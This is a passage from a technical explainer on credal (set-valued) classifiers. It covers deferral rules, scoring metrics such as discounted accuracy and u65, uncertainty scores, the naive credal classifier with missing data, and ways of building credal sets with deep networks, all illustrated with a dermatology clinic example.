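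Gamma-maximin is useful for deferral when review is one of the options. With the clinic's earlier costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, the worst expected cost of a label is 10 × (1 − its lower probability). The program then answers only if some label's lower probability is above 0.9. This is Chow's rule with a lower probability in place of a single probability. Under this rule, the program sends the group of marks that was malignant in 510 of 1,000 cases to the doctor, while under maximality it answers "malignant".

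### Scoring a list of labels

Researchers often describe a credal classifier's performance with four numbers. Suppose the clinic tests one on 100 rashes. It returns a single label for 80 of them and is right on 72, so its determinacy is 80% and its single-label accuracy is 90%. It returns two labels for 15 rashes, including the true one 12 times, and all three labels for the other five. Set accuracy is the share of these indeterminate answers that contain the true label, here 17 out of 20, or 85%. Their average size is 2.25 labels.

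The four numbers describe the classifier well but can't be used to rank it against others. For example, a classifier that always returned every label would have a set accuracy of 100%. Discounted accuracy combines accuracy and the number of labels returned into one score. An answer with k labels earns 1/k if the true label is among them and 0 otherwise.

Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive this formula from a bet. An imaginary bookmaker accepts only single labels and pays 1 for a correct one. A classifier that returns k labels can bet by drawing one of them at random. Suppose the true label is among the k. If the classifier draws all k labels equally often, it wins 1/k on average whichever of them is true. If it draws them unequally, some label has a chance below 1/k, and the classifier would average less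 than 1/k if that label were always the true one. So 1/k is the largest average that the classifier can guarantee, and the bookmaker can pay that amount for the whole set.

Discounted accuracy therefore gives a list the same expected score as a random draw from it. The answer "eczema or psoriasis" contains the true label with probability 0.72 and earns 0.5 when it does, so its expected score is 0.36. A coin toss between the two is right with probability 0.36, so its expected score is also 0.36. A classifier that always picks one label from the credal classifier's list will score higher if its picks are even slightly better than random.

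Zaffalon and colleagues think discounted accuracy undervalues returning a list of labels. They compare a physician who always lists every possible disease with one who always names a single disease but is in effect guessing. Both have the same discounted accuracy, but the first is honest about not knowing. To value this difference, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) includes the decision-maker's aversion to risk in the score. When the truth is one of two labels, listing both earns 0.5 for certain, while picking one by coin toss earns 0 or 1. Someone who dislikes variable results will prefer the certain 0.5, just as many people would prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100.

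A curve that flattens as the reward grows expresses this preference. If z is the discounted accuracy of an answer, the two standard curves are

u65 = 1.6z − 0.6z² and u80 = 2.2z − 1.2z².

Both curves score a wrong answer 0 and a correct single label 1. A two-label list that contains the correct label has z = 0.5, and scores 0.65 on the first curve and 0.80 on the second. Zaffalon and colleagues (2011) consider values from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable. They support 0.65 by comparing it with the F1 score from information retrieval, which would give the same list about 0.67.

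The table compares the clinic's classifier with a rival that always returns one label and is right on 82 of the 100 rashes.

| Score | Correct list of two | Correct list of three | Credal classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 79.7% | 82% |
| u65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 82.1% | 82% |
| u80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 84.6% | 82% |

These scores still penalise lists that are too long. Nguyen applied E-admissibility to random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. On one data set, with 990 cases and 11 classes, the u65 score was 17.75% when the credal set included all 100 trees. Always returning all 11 labels would score about 14%. The best of Nguyen's methods dropped the trees furthest from a central prediction, using held-out data to choose how many, and scored 92.35%. A few unusual trees can evidently make a credal set too wide for any of these rules to be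 useful.

### Testing the premium

With two labels, the choice of premium determines which classifier scores higher. If an ordinary classifier agrees with a credal one whenever the credal one returns a single label, the credal classifier scores higher only when the ordinary one's accuracy on the remaining cases is below the value given to a two-label answer. Zaffalon and colleagues trained classifiers on small samples from a set of chess endgames. On the cases where the credal classifier returned both labels, naive Bayes was right between 59% and 65% of the time. The credal classifier scored slightly higher with two-label answers valued at 0.65, but a value of 0.60 would have put naive Bayes slightly ahead.

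The argument from risk also weakens when there are many predictions, because good and bad guesses average out. Zaffalon and colleagues compare always returning both labels with always guessing, using a logarithmic curve for the total reward. They calculate that the advantage of returning both is about 0.063 for two predictions and 0.005 for a hundred. Risk is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid guessing for a patient who receives one diagnosis than for a company sorting a million emails.

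A more basic problem is that the premium does not depend on why the classifier returned a list. On u65, any two-label classifier raises its expected score by returning both labels whenever its top probability is below 0.65, even if it has only one distribution and a thousand similar cases. This is Chow's rule again, with a threshold of 0.65. For the rash, averaging the two models gives the single distribution (0.36, 0.36, 0.28). The expected u65 score is then 0.36 for one label, 0.468 for the top two and 0.467 for all three, so a program using the average should return eczema and psoriasis. On u80 it should return all three. Beating a forced single answer on u65 therefore does not show that a credal classifier needed its credal set. A fairer comparison is with a single-distribution classifier that may also return lists.

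A system that defers has a better reason than risk aversion to give lists a premium, because a doctor reviews each list and may pick the correct label. Suppose again that a review costs a tenth as much as an error. If a correct label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a two-label list is worth the doctor's accuracy on such cases minus 0.1. The value 0.65 is then right if doctors resolve 75% of these cases correctly, and 0.80 is right if they resolve 90%. If the doctor can only guess, the list is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. The clinic can measure its doctors' accuracy instead of borrowing a standard curve, but it would need to estimate the cost of reviewers' time with similar care.

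### Setting the price by application

A single curve also doesn't reflect which labels are on the list. Doctors often treat both eczema and psoriasis with steroid creams, which can make ringworm worse. "Eczema or psoriasis" may therefore be almost as useful as a single label, while "eczema or ringworm" leaves the doctor unsure whether to use a steroid cream.

Ma and Denœux summarise a proposal by Yang, Destercke and Masson, who set out properties that any valuation of lists should have and others that depend on the application. Their method starts from a table that gives the value of every single guess for every true label. In the worked example from Ma and Denœux, the value of a list is a power mean of the values of its labels,

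((u1^p + ... + uk^p)/k)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the plain average, which equals discounted accuracy when all errors are worth 0. A larger p moves the list's value closer to that of its best label. For two-label lists, p ≈ 1.6 matches u65 and p ≈ 3.1 matches u80. Suppose the true condition is eczema, and the clinic values a guess of psoriasis at 0.8 and a guess of ringworm at 0. With p = 4, "eczema or psoriasis" is worth 0.92 and "eczema or ringworm" is worth 0.84.

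Ma and Denœux offer an alternative with an adjustable tolerance for imprecision, which runs from 0.5, where a list is worth the average of its labels, to 1, where it is worth as much as its best label. Their program returns the list with the highest worst-case value. On the 625 cases, it returned a single label 100% of the time at a tolerance of 0.5, about 70% at 0.8 and 0% at 1. At a tolerance of 1 it always returned all three labels, so its average score was perfect even though its answers were useless.

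Both methods calculate the value of a list from the values of single guesses. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can't account for a doctor who handles one pair of conditions well and another badly. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) offers an adjustable metric for the related problem of comparing credal classifiers with Bayesian and other kinds.

### Reducing the set to a score

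Some recent classifiers still return lists, including the one in *Credal Discrete Classifier* (Chen et al., 2025). Classifiers built on deep networks now commonly report a single label or distribution instead, and reduce the credal set to an uncertainty score. A system can then defer the cases with the highest scores and directly control how many go to review, but the reviewer no longer learns which labels remained possible.

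Many of these scores use entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, with the formula

H(p) = −(p1 log2 p1 + ... + pk log2 pk).

Entropy is 0 when one label is certain and highest when all labels are equally probable. The entropy gap is the largest entropy in the credal set minus the smallest. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) treats the largest entropy as total uncertainty and the gap as its epistemic part. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) also bases its scores on the largest and smallest entropies, and *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) says it uses them because they are easy to compute.

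The smallest entropy is easy to find because it always occurs at one of the models, but the largest may occur at a mixture of them. For the rash, both models have an entropy of 1.27 bits, while their average has 1.58, so the gap is 0.30. A program that checked only the two models would report a gap of 0, although they disagree completely about eczema and psoriasis.

Gamma-maximin can also reduce the set to a single answer. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* applies the rule to whole distributions instead of labels. In one special case, with a standard penalty for misplaced probability, the rule selects the highest-entropy distribution in the set. For the rash, that distribution is (0.36, 0.36, 0.28), which gives ringworm the lowest probability, even though gamma-maximin over single labels picked ringworm.

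Researchers often judge uncertainty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve shows the share of cases that are flagged among those that should be, and the share flagged by mistake among the rest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that should be flagged has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that should not, counting ties as half. If two unfamiliar photographs score 0.3 and 0.5 and three familiar ones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the unfamiliar photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A score that ranks cases no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

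AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar cases are, but a reviewer's workload does. A threshold might catch 90% of unfamiliar photographs and wrongly flag 10% of familiar ones. With ten unfamiliar photographs and 1,000 familiar ones, the doctor would then have to review nine unfamiliar photographs and 100 familiar ones.

### Objections to the entropy gap

Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the gap is only what remains after subtracting one quantity from another. It measures doubt about how random the outcome is, which differs from doubt about the label. Suppose there are two labels and the probability of "malignant" runs from 0 to 0.2. Every distribution then favours "benign", yet the gap is 0.72 bits. If the probability runs from 0.4 to 0.6, an equally wide interval, the distributions disagree about the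 label, but the gap is only 0.03 bits.

They tested this and other scores with random forests on nine data sets, using accuracy-rejection curves, which show how accuracy on the remaining cases changes as a program rejects more of the cases with the highest scores. The entropy gap did clearly worse than most of the alternatives, including the plain width of the interval.

For two labels, Hüllermeier and colleagues propose a total score equal to the smaller of 1 − a and b, where a and b are the lower and upper probabilities of either label. For the clinic's interval of 0.6 to 0.8, the score is 0.4. Half of that is the interval's width of 0.2, and the other 0.2 is the smallest chance of error that any distribution in the set allows. Except in ties, the score is above 0.5 exactly when a credal classifier would return both labels, so it keeps the information that the entropy gap loses.

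Extending such scores to more than two labels took longer. In *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) found that volume is a suitable measure for two labels but not for more. The rash example shows one reason, because its credal set is a line segment inside a triangle of possible distributions and so has zero area however far apart the two models are.

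Xabier González-García and colleagues use distance instead in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and the epistemic score is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. For the rash, the largest distance is 0.52, so the score is 0.26. The total score is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any label, which gives 0.72 for the rash. Deferring whenever the total score is 0.1 or more gives the same decisions as gamma-maximin with the clinic's costs.

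On 59 data sets with up to ten classes, the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 86.8 for the new epistemic score and 79.5 for the entropy gap. On five data sets with more classes, the averages were 89.8 and 84.5. On the smaller test sets, the new score took about 0.004 seconds per set and the entropy gap about nine seconds. A weakness of the new score is that one badly calibrated model can increase the largest distance.

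In the same experiments, scores for aleatoric uncertainty did better than either epistemic score, at 89.2 on the smaller problems. When test cases resemble the training data, many errors probably come from overlapping classes, which aleatoric scores detect. Accuracy-rejection curves on such data therefore show which score best predicts ordinary mistakes, but give little evidence of which would best detect a photograph unlike anything in the clinic's records.

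## The naive credal classifier and its results on small data sets

The clinic's earlier intervals came from counts of similar past cases, but with twenty features per case, a new case will rarely match any past one exactly. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by counting each feature separately. It multiplies a label's frequency by the frequency of each observed feature value among past cases with that label, as if features were independent within each label. The naive credal classifier does the same but replaces the single prior with the imprecise Dirichlet model. *Credal Classification for Mining Environmental Data* (2002) gave an early reason for this change. It reported that common priors meant to express ignorance outweighed the information in an agricultural data set and produced overconfident predictions.

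### Counting, then finding the worst prior

Suppose the clinic has records of twelve marks, with two features each.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 6 | 6 |
| Irregular border | 4 | 1 |
| Uneven colour | 4 | 2 |
| Even colour | 2 | 4 |

A new mark has an irregular border and an uneven colour. To test whether "malignant" dominates "benign", the program finds the prior that is worst for "malignant". With s = 1, the one imaginary case under that prior is a benign mark with the same features as the new one. The benign counts rise to 7 cases, 2 irregular borders and 3 uneven colours. "Malignant" then scores 6 × 4/6 × 4/6 = 2.67 and "benign" scores 7 × 2/7 × 3/7 = 0.86. Even under this prior, "malignant" is 3.1 times as probable, so the program drops "benign".

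A second mark has an irregular border and an even colour. Under the prior least favourable to "malignant", that label scores 6 × 4/6 × 2/6 = 1.33 and "benign" scores 7 × 2/7 × 5/7 = 1.43. The ratio is 0.93, so "malignant" does not dominate "benign". "Benign" falls even further short of dominating "malignant", so the program returns both labels. Naive Bayes with the imaginary case spread evenly would have returned "malignant" for both marks, with probabilities of 87% and 64%.

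Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, give the general test. Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of past cases with the first and second label, and let a1, ..., ak and b1, ..., bk count how many of them share each of the new case's k feature values. If x is the part of the imaginary weight s that goes to the second label, the first label dominates when the smallest value of

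((n2 + x)/(n1 + s − x))^(k−1) × (a1 × ... × ak)/((b1 + x) × ... × (bk + x))

for x between 0 and s is above 1. In the clinic's example the smallest value is at x = 1. With more features it can lie in between, because an imaginary case of the first label with the wrong feature values also hurts that label. The function is convex, so a standard search finds its lowest point quickly. The program runs the test for every ordered pair of labels and returns those that no other label dominates.

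### When one empty cell blocks a label

If any of the counts a1, ..., ak is zero, the expression is zero. So if one of the new case's feature values has never appeared with a label, that label cannot dominate any other, however strongly the other features favour it.

*Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier* (Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, 2011) gives an example with 50 past cases of label A and 50 of label B. A new case has two feature values. The first appeared in all 50 cases of A and one of B, and the second in no case of A and one of B. Naive Bayes with a uniform prior returns A, with a probability of about 89% if both features have two possible values. The credal classifier returns both labels, because under some of its priors the second value is practically impossible for A. A related problem is that, for most inputs, the classifier also returns any label that has no past cases.

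The restricted IDM, which is the earlier mixture of the IDM with a uniform prior, fixes this by giving every combination of label and feature value at least a small imaginary count. Antonucci and colleagues give the uniform prior a weight of 0.05 by default, but in their example with two-valued features, the classifier returns A alone only when the weight reaches roughly 0.26.

*Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier* (Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different fix, which uses the lower and upper probabilities of each label when estimating the feature frequencies. On 34 data sets, it raised average determinacy from 60% to 91.5%. Accuracy on single-label answers fell from 87% to 82%, as expected when a classifier gives single labels in more of the hard cases.

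The 60% figure makes the original method look worse than it is, because Moral-García and colleagues compute the lowest score for one label and the highest for the other separately, which in effect uses the same imaginary case twice. For the clinic's first mark, this would reduce the ratio from 3.1 to 2.3, and the reduction grows with the number of features. On three of their data sets, the original classifier never returned just one label.

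Their main example also shows that a repair can go too far. Of 50 past cases, 48 have the common label and two have the rare one. A new case has one feature value that never appeared with the common label but appeared in one of the two rare cases. The new method returns only the common label, which Moral-García and colleagues consider the intuitive answer. Yet naive Bayes with Laplace's prior would give the rare label a probability of about 53%, so returning both labels seems more reasonable.

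### Results on 18 data sets

Corani and Zaffalon tested their classifier on 18 public data sets. They converted numerical features into categories, used half of each data set for training and half for testing, and deleted each feature value with a probability of 5%. They repeated the deletion 100 times and averaged the results, but used the same training and test cases each time. The averages therefore give little information about how the results would vary with a different training half.

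Naive Bayes was right on 80.5% of all test cases. The credal classifier returned a single label for 91.1% of them, almost always the same label as naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was right on 83.2% of these cases, but on only 48.4% of the cases where the credal classifier returned several labels. Its accuracy was lower on the latter in all 18 data sets. This is good evidence that disagreement among priors identifies cases where naive Bayes is unreliable.

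The lists were fairly informative. On the data sets with more than two labels, which had 8.8 labels on average, indeterminate answers contained an average of 2.6 labels and included the true one 84.0% of the time.

The results behind these averages vary widely between data sets. On a data set of glass samples with only about 100 training cases, determinacy was 52.1%. On a data set of 26 letters it was 91.6%, but the indeterminate answers contained the true letter only 57.7% of the time. Naive Bayes was right on 22.0% of those cases, so the lists still improved on its guesses. On ecoli, a data set with eight labels, the lists averaged 3.8 labels, while the single guess from naive Bayes was right two thirds of the time, so a reviewer might prefer that guess with a warning.

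### Whether a confidence threshold would do as well

Naive Bayes already reports a probability for its answer, so a simple threshold on that probability might find the same doubtful cases as the credal classifier. A threshold would have found nearly the same cases on spect, a small data set with two labels. Corani and Zaffalon trained both classifiers on 67 cases from it. The credal classifier returned both labels for every case where naive Bayes gave a top probability below 75%, and naive Bayes was no more accurate than random guessing on those cases.

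On Spambase, however, which had about 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier returned a single label for about 40% of the cases where naive Bayes reported a probability between 50% and 55%. With that much data, the same label could be slightly more probable under every prior.

The strongest evidence for the credal set comes from the cases where naive Bayes was confident. Across the 18 data sets, naive Bayes gave its answer a probability above 90% in 62% of cases. The credal classifier returned several labels for 1.5% of these confident predictions. Naive Bayes was right on only 54% of that group, compared with 94% of the other confident predictions. A rule that deferred when naive Bayes's probability fell below a threshold of 90% or lower would not have flagged any of that group.

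However, the credal classifier missed most of the confident errors. Out of 1,000 confident predictions, it would flag 15, of which about seven would be wrong. About 59 of the other 985 would also be wrong, so it catches roughly one confident error in ten. The rest presumably have causes that changing the prior doesn't reveal, such as overlapping classes or dependent features.

The comparison also doesn't show which method would do better if both could flag equally many cases. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, come closer to answering this with a robustness score derived from credal classification. They start with a single distribution and enlarge a set around it until the prediction becomes indeterminate. The size of the set at that point is the prediction's robustness score.

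One way to enlarge the set is to mix each probability distribution in the model with an arbitrary one, giving the arbitrary one a weight ε. With the raw frequencies in the clinic's table, the first mark keeps its label until ε reaches about 0.22, and the second until about 0.08. These thresholds would be the same if the table had twelve million cases in the same proportions, because they measure how wrong the model can be before its answer changes, not how much evidence supports it.

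On 11 data sets, Detavernier and De Bock rejected the least robust predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes, the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve was between 0.877 and 0.884 for three versions of the robustness score, against 0.879 for the top probability. At a rejection rate of 10%, the accuracy of all three versions was within about a quarter of a percentage point of that for the top probability. Robustness had a clearer advantage for generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, with areas of 0.878 to 0.880 against 0.842. So for naive Bayes, a threshold on the top probability does about as well as robustness on average, though a credal set can find some errors that the threshold misses.

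Robustness scores may have a larger advantage over uncertainty scores when the training set is small. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) generated artificial data with three labels and four features, then varied the size of the training set and how closely it matched the test data. They report that robustness scores kept working well when the training data were scarce or didn't match the test data, while uncertainty scores became less useful.

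### Missing values and caution that does not fade

The results so far assume that values go missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing does not depend on what it is. Often it does, as when a doctor skips a measurement because the patient looks healthy. Corani and Zaffalon's version of the classifier, NCC2, lets the user specify which features have values missing at random. For all other features, it assumes that whether a value is missing may depend on what it is.

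For those features, NCC2 allows for every way of filling in the missing values. When it tests whether one label dominates another, it treats missing values in past cases of the first label as different from the new case's value, and those in past cases of the second label as matching it. If the new case also has missing values, the first label must dominate the second for every way of filling them in.

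This caution made the classifier return a single label far less often. When Corani and Zaffalon deleted 5% of values at random but set NCC2 to treat every deletion as possibly selective, determinacy fell from 91.1% to 33.0%. The indeterminate answers contained 6.0 labels on average. They included the true label 97.9% of the time, but naive Bayes was right on 74.2% of the same cases with a single label. On a set of chess endgames, determinacy fell from 98.4% to 5.4%.

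More data would not solve this problem. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records of malignant marks. Fifty don't describe the border, and 570 of the other 950 describe it as irregular. If the gaps are random, the best estimate of the share with irregular borders is 60%. If they might not be random, the share could be anywhere from 57% to 62%. A million records with the same percentages would give the same range. The prior, by contrast, would still contribute only one imaginary case, so its effect on the share would shrink from about a tenth of a percentage point to about a ten-thousandth.

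Having more features makes the problem worse. If each of 40 features has a 5% chance of being missing, 87% of new cases lack at least one. When Corani and Zaffalon tripled the rate at which they deleted values from waveform, a data set with 40 features, determinacy fell to 1.2%.

Selectively missing data can reduce accuracy enough to justify the caution, though. In another experiment, Corani and Zaffalon used three votes by each of 435 members of the US Congress to predict their party. They hid two of the votes for many members of one party in the training data and for many members of the other party in the test data. Cross-validation on the training data put naive Bayes's accuracy at 88.2%, but it was right on only 71.4% of the test cases. The cautious classifier returned one label for 55.3% of the test cases and was right on 99.2% of them. Naive Bayes was right on only 37.1% of the rest.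 This pattern of missing votes was almost the worst case, and the experiment doesn't measure how often such patterns occur in practice.

Knowing how values went missing can restore much of the lost determinacy. After Corani and Zaffalon reduced the waveform data set to 14 features, determinacy at the higher deletion rate was 10.2%. It rose to 58.5% when they declared that values in half of those features were missing at random.

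Partial knowledge of a missing value can help too. In a data set about eucalyptus trees, 35 test cases lacked a rating of the tree's vigour, and the cautious classifier returned all five labels for each of them. Every label had at least one vigour rating it had never appeared with, so the zero-count fault blocked every comparison. When Corani and Zaffalon narrowed the missing rating from seven possible values to five, the classifier returned only the correct label for 32 of the 35 cases. The clinic could do something similar by recording why a doctor skipped a test, if the reason rules out some results.

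### Other ways to build the set

Antonucci and colleagues build the credal set from the likelihood instead of from priors. They keep every naive Bayes model that gives the data at least α times the probability that the best-fitting model does. They also include the new case in the data, with its label unknown, which reduces the zero-count problem. In their example with 50 cases of each label, the classifier returns A alone when α is at least 0.22.

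This set shrinks more slowly than the IDM's, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, because it allows for sampling variation, while the IDM allows only for the choice of prior. The two can therefore give different results when labels are nearly tied. When 510 of 1,000 similar marks were malignant, the IDM returned "malignant" alone. A likelihood set with α = 0.75 would contain every share from about 0.498 to 0.522, so it would return both labels.

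The IDM and likelihood versions left similar cases undecided once Antonucci and colleagues matched their determinacy. With 25 artificial training cases, both returned a single label 90.1% of the time and were right on 90.4% of those cases. Naive Bayes was right on 54.5% of the cases that the IDM version left undecided and 52.8% of those that the likelihood version did. On nine real data sets with two labels, the default settings gave determinacies of 96.3% and 94.3%, and almost identical discounted accuracy.

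The discrete Bayesian classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions and estimates label probabilities within each, rather than counting each feature separately. In *Robust Discrete Bayesian Classifier Under Covariate and Label Noise*, Chen, Gilet and colleagues (2024) let a case belong partly to several regions, which improved performance and resistance to noise. Chen's credal discrete classifier (2025) represents doubt about the estimated probabilities with belief functions, which can assign weight to groups of possibilities as well as to single ones. Each decision then has a range of expected losses, and the classifier can return several labels. It often matched or outperformed ordinary classifiers on benchmark data. Regions can capture combinations of features that naive Bayes treats as independent, but each region needs enough cases of its own.

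### What small tables can show

Small data sets are a good test of the basic idea because the classifier can find the worst prior exactly. If the cases it returned several labels for had been no harder than the others, there would be little reason to expect better results from approximate versions of the method. Small data sets are also still common. A hospital may have only a few hundred records of a rare disease, for example.

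These results are much weaker evidence about systems trained on millions of images or documents. In Corani and Zaffalon's main experiment, the training and test cases came from the same data set, so low accuracy on flagged cases doesn't show that the classifier would flag an unfamiliar kind of input. The comparison with naive Bayes also favours credal methods, because a better calibrated model would make fewer confident errors for a credal classifier to flag.

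The credal set also inherits the assumptions of the models inside it. Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of malignant marks and 40% of benign ones, both labels are equally common, and the records list the border ten times under different names. The true probability that a mark with an irregular border is malignant is 60%, but naive Bayes counts the same evidence ten times and gives about 98%. With enough records, every prior in the IDM leads to nearly the same figure, so the credal classifier returns "malignant" alone.

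Modern image and language models do not assume independent features, but they make other assumptions, which every member of a credal set may share. They also store no table of counts, so a program cannot use one to calculate the worst prior with a formula in one variable.

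## Building sets of probabilities with deep networks, and what it costs

A neural network gives each label a score called a logit, and a final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes the logits. Many settings of the weights can fit the training photographs about equally well, so a natural credal set would contain the predictions from all of those settings.

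Relative likelihood makes this idea precise. A network's likelihood is the probability it gives to all the training labels together. The network counts as plausible if its likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best network's, the rule Antonucci and colleagues applied to naive Bayes. The lower and upper probabilities of "malignant" for a new photograph are then the smallest and largest values that any plausible network gives. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* describes computing these bounds over all networks as infeasible. ResNet18, the fairly small image network used in most of the experiments below, has about 11 million weights. A program would have to search combinations of these weights again for every label of every new photograph, and could rarely be sure it had found the lowest value.

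An exact answer might also be close to vacuous for almost any input, because flexible networks can fit the same training data and still disagree about new photographs. A practical method therefore has to leave out some networks that fit the data, and its intervals depend heavily on which ones it leaves out.

### Sets from several networks

Credal Bayesian deep learning is the closest to the older methods. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights, and training turns this into a posterior. The credal version repeats the process for several priors, computes a prediction from each posterior, and takes all the weighted averages of those predictions as its credal set.

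The results depend on details that each tester has to choose. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* notes that the method's original paper lists no settings for the priors. It uses ten normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3, and averages 20 draws from each posterior. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses priors with varied centres and widths, and draws only one set of weights from each posterior. A single draw adds randomness, so two networks in this version could disagree even if they had the same prior.

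The credal wrapper builds a credal set from an ordinary deep ensemble, without a set of priors. The ensemble's members differ only because training started from different random weights. The wrapper records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each label, and the credal set contains every distribution within these limits. This set, called a box, can be larger than the set of weighted averages of the members' predictions. In an earlier example, two models gave eczema, psoriasis and ringworm probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.38, 0.28, 0.34). Eczema leads psoriasis by 0.10 in both models and in every average of them, but the box also contains (0.38, 0.40, 0.22), where psoriasis leads. A program that uses the dominance rule therefore returns eczema alone from the averages, and both eczema and psoriasis from the box.

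Credal ensembling uses the weighted averages instead, and can first discard the members whose predictions lie furthest from a central one. Discarding helped a great deal with Nguyen's forests of 100 trees. But according to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, earlier tests on detecting unfamiliar images with ensembles of about ten networks went best when nothing was discarded. Without discarding, the wrapper and credal ensembling use the same networks and differ only in how they fill the space between the predictions.

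Interval-output networks directly predict a lower and an upper probability for each label. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples and the lower ones only to the examples with the largest errors, by default the worst half. The method usually trains several networks as an ensemble.

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that the members of all the ensembles described so far disagree mainly because of random starting weights. This disagreement shows how sensitive training is to chance, but little about what the data leave open. They propose CreDRO, which trains each member to handle a different amount of change between the training data and the data met in use.

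CreDRO does this by choosing which examples each member learns from. At each training step, it updates the member using only the examples in a batch on which that member currently has the highest error. With five members and batches of 128, the first learns from the worst 64 examples, the next three from the worst 80, 96 and 112, and the last from all 128. For a member that keeps a share δ of the examples, this approximates training against the worst future population in which no example counts more than 1/δ times as much as it does now. If 10% of the clinic's photographs come from an old camera, the first member is trained for populations in which they make up as much as 20%, and the last is trained for a population that stays the same. Wang and colleagues advise against shares below one half because training can become unstable.

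The examples with the largest errors may have wrong labels. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly changing 10% and then 20% of the training labels. The average CreDRO member was right on 90.3% and 84.7% of clean test images respectively, slightly more often than the average member of an ordinary ensemble. But random mislabelling is a mild test. If labellers consistently miss one kind of melanoma, photographs of it will have large errors throughout training, and the method will keep emphasising the wrong label.

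The relative-likelihood method applies the definition of a plausible network more directly. It trains one reference network fully, then trains others from deliberately varied starting points and stops each one when its likelihood reaches α times the reference's. If the reference is close to the best possible network, every member is plausible as defined above. But ten networks cover only part of the range of all plausible networks, so the intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount.

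### Shifting the outputs of one network

Decalibration, the method that Hofman and colleagues propose, needs only one trained network. For each label, the program adds the same number t to that label's logit for every training example and recalculates the likelihood. It raises t from zero until the likelihood falls to a fraction α of its original value, then lowers t from zero until the likelihood falls to the same level. Adding each of these two values of t to the label's logit for a new photograph gives the label's upper and lower probabilities.

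Suppose the clinic has 100 training photographs, half of them malignant, and its network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. With α = 0.95, the logit for "malignant" can move by about 0.107 in either direction. A new photograph with a predicted probability of malignancy of 0.5 then gets an interval of 0.473–0.527, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.89–0.91. With 10,000 training photographs and the same network outputs, the first interval shrinks to 0.497–0.503.

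The method is fast because the shifts that keep the likelihood high enough always form a single interval, whose two ends are easy to find. K labels require 2K of these searches, which the program runs only once rather than for every photograph. Hofman and colleagues also consider shifting all the logits at once, which would allow more varied distributions. Upper probabilities would still be easy to find, but lower ones would require a search that can get stuck before reaching the minimum, so their experiments shift one logit at a time.

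This simplification has a serious drawback. If the network gives a label the probability p, a shift of t changes it to

p·e^t / (p·e^t + 1 − p).

The new value depends only on p and t, and t is the same for every photograph, so the network's single predicted distribution determines the whole credal set. Suppose the network gives 0.5 to both of the clinic's original photographs, one showing a familiar mark with a thousand precedents and the other a mark unlike any on record. Decalibration then gives them the same interval. The interval's width reflects how much training data there is overall, but not how much of it resembles the photograph.

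### Counting similar cases in the network's feature space

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* introduces CreWare, which also uses a single network but does look for similar cases. Before its last layer, the network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and photographs that it treats alike have similar embeddings. CreWare stores the embeddings of all the training photographs. For a new photograph, it finds the 200 nearest training examples and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls quickly with distance. The weights of the examples with a given label add up to that label's evidence, and the total over all labels is the evidence e. The central estimate, p̂, is each label's share of e.

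From here CreWare treats the evidence as if it were a count. A candidate distribution p makes the nearby labels less probable than p̂ does, by a factor whose logarithm is −e × KL(p̂ ‖ p). KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p̂ ‖ p) = p̂1 log(p̂1/p1) + ... + p̂K log(p̂K/pK).

Keeping the candidates with a relative likelihood of at least α therefore means keeping those with

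KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e.

These distributions form a ball around p̂ whose radius is inversely proportional to the evidence. The lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities within the ball.

When the evidence is split evenly between two labels, p̂ is 0.5 and the condition becomes 4p(1 − p) ≥ α^(2/e). With α = 0.95 and evidence of 1, the interval for the probability of "malignant" runs from 0.344 to 0.656. With evidence of 100, it runs from 0.484 to 0.516. The table compares these intervals with those from the imprecise Dirichlet model, using the same evidence as counts and s = 1. It also includes the case where all the similar examples are malignant.

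| Evidence | CreWare, even split | IDM, even split | CreWare, all malignant | IDM, all malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
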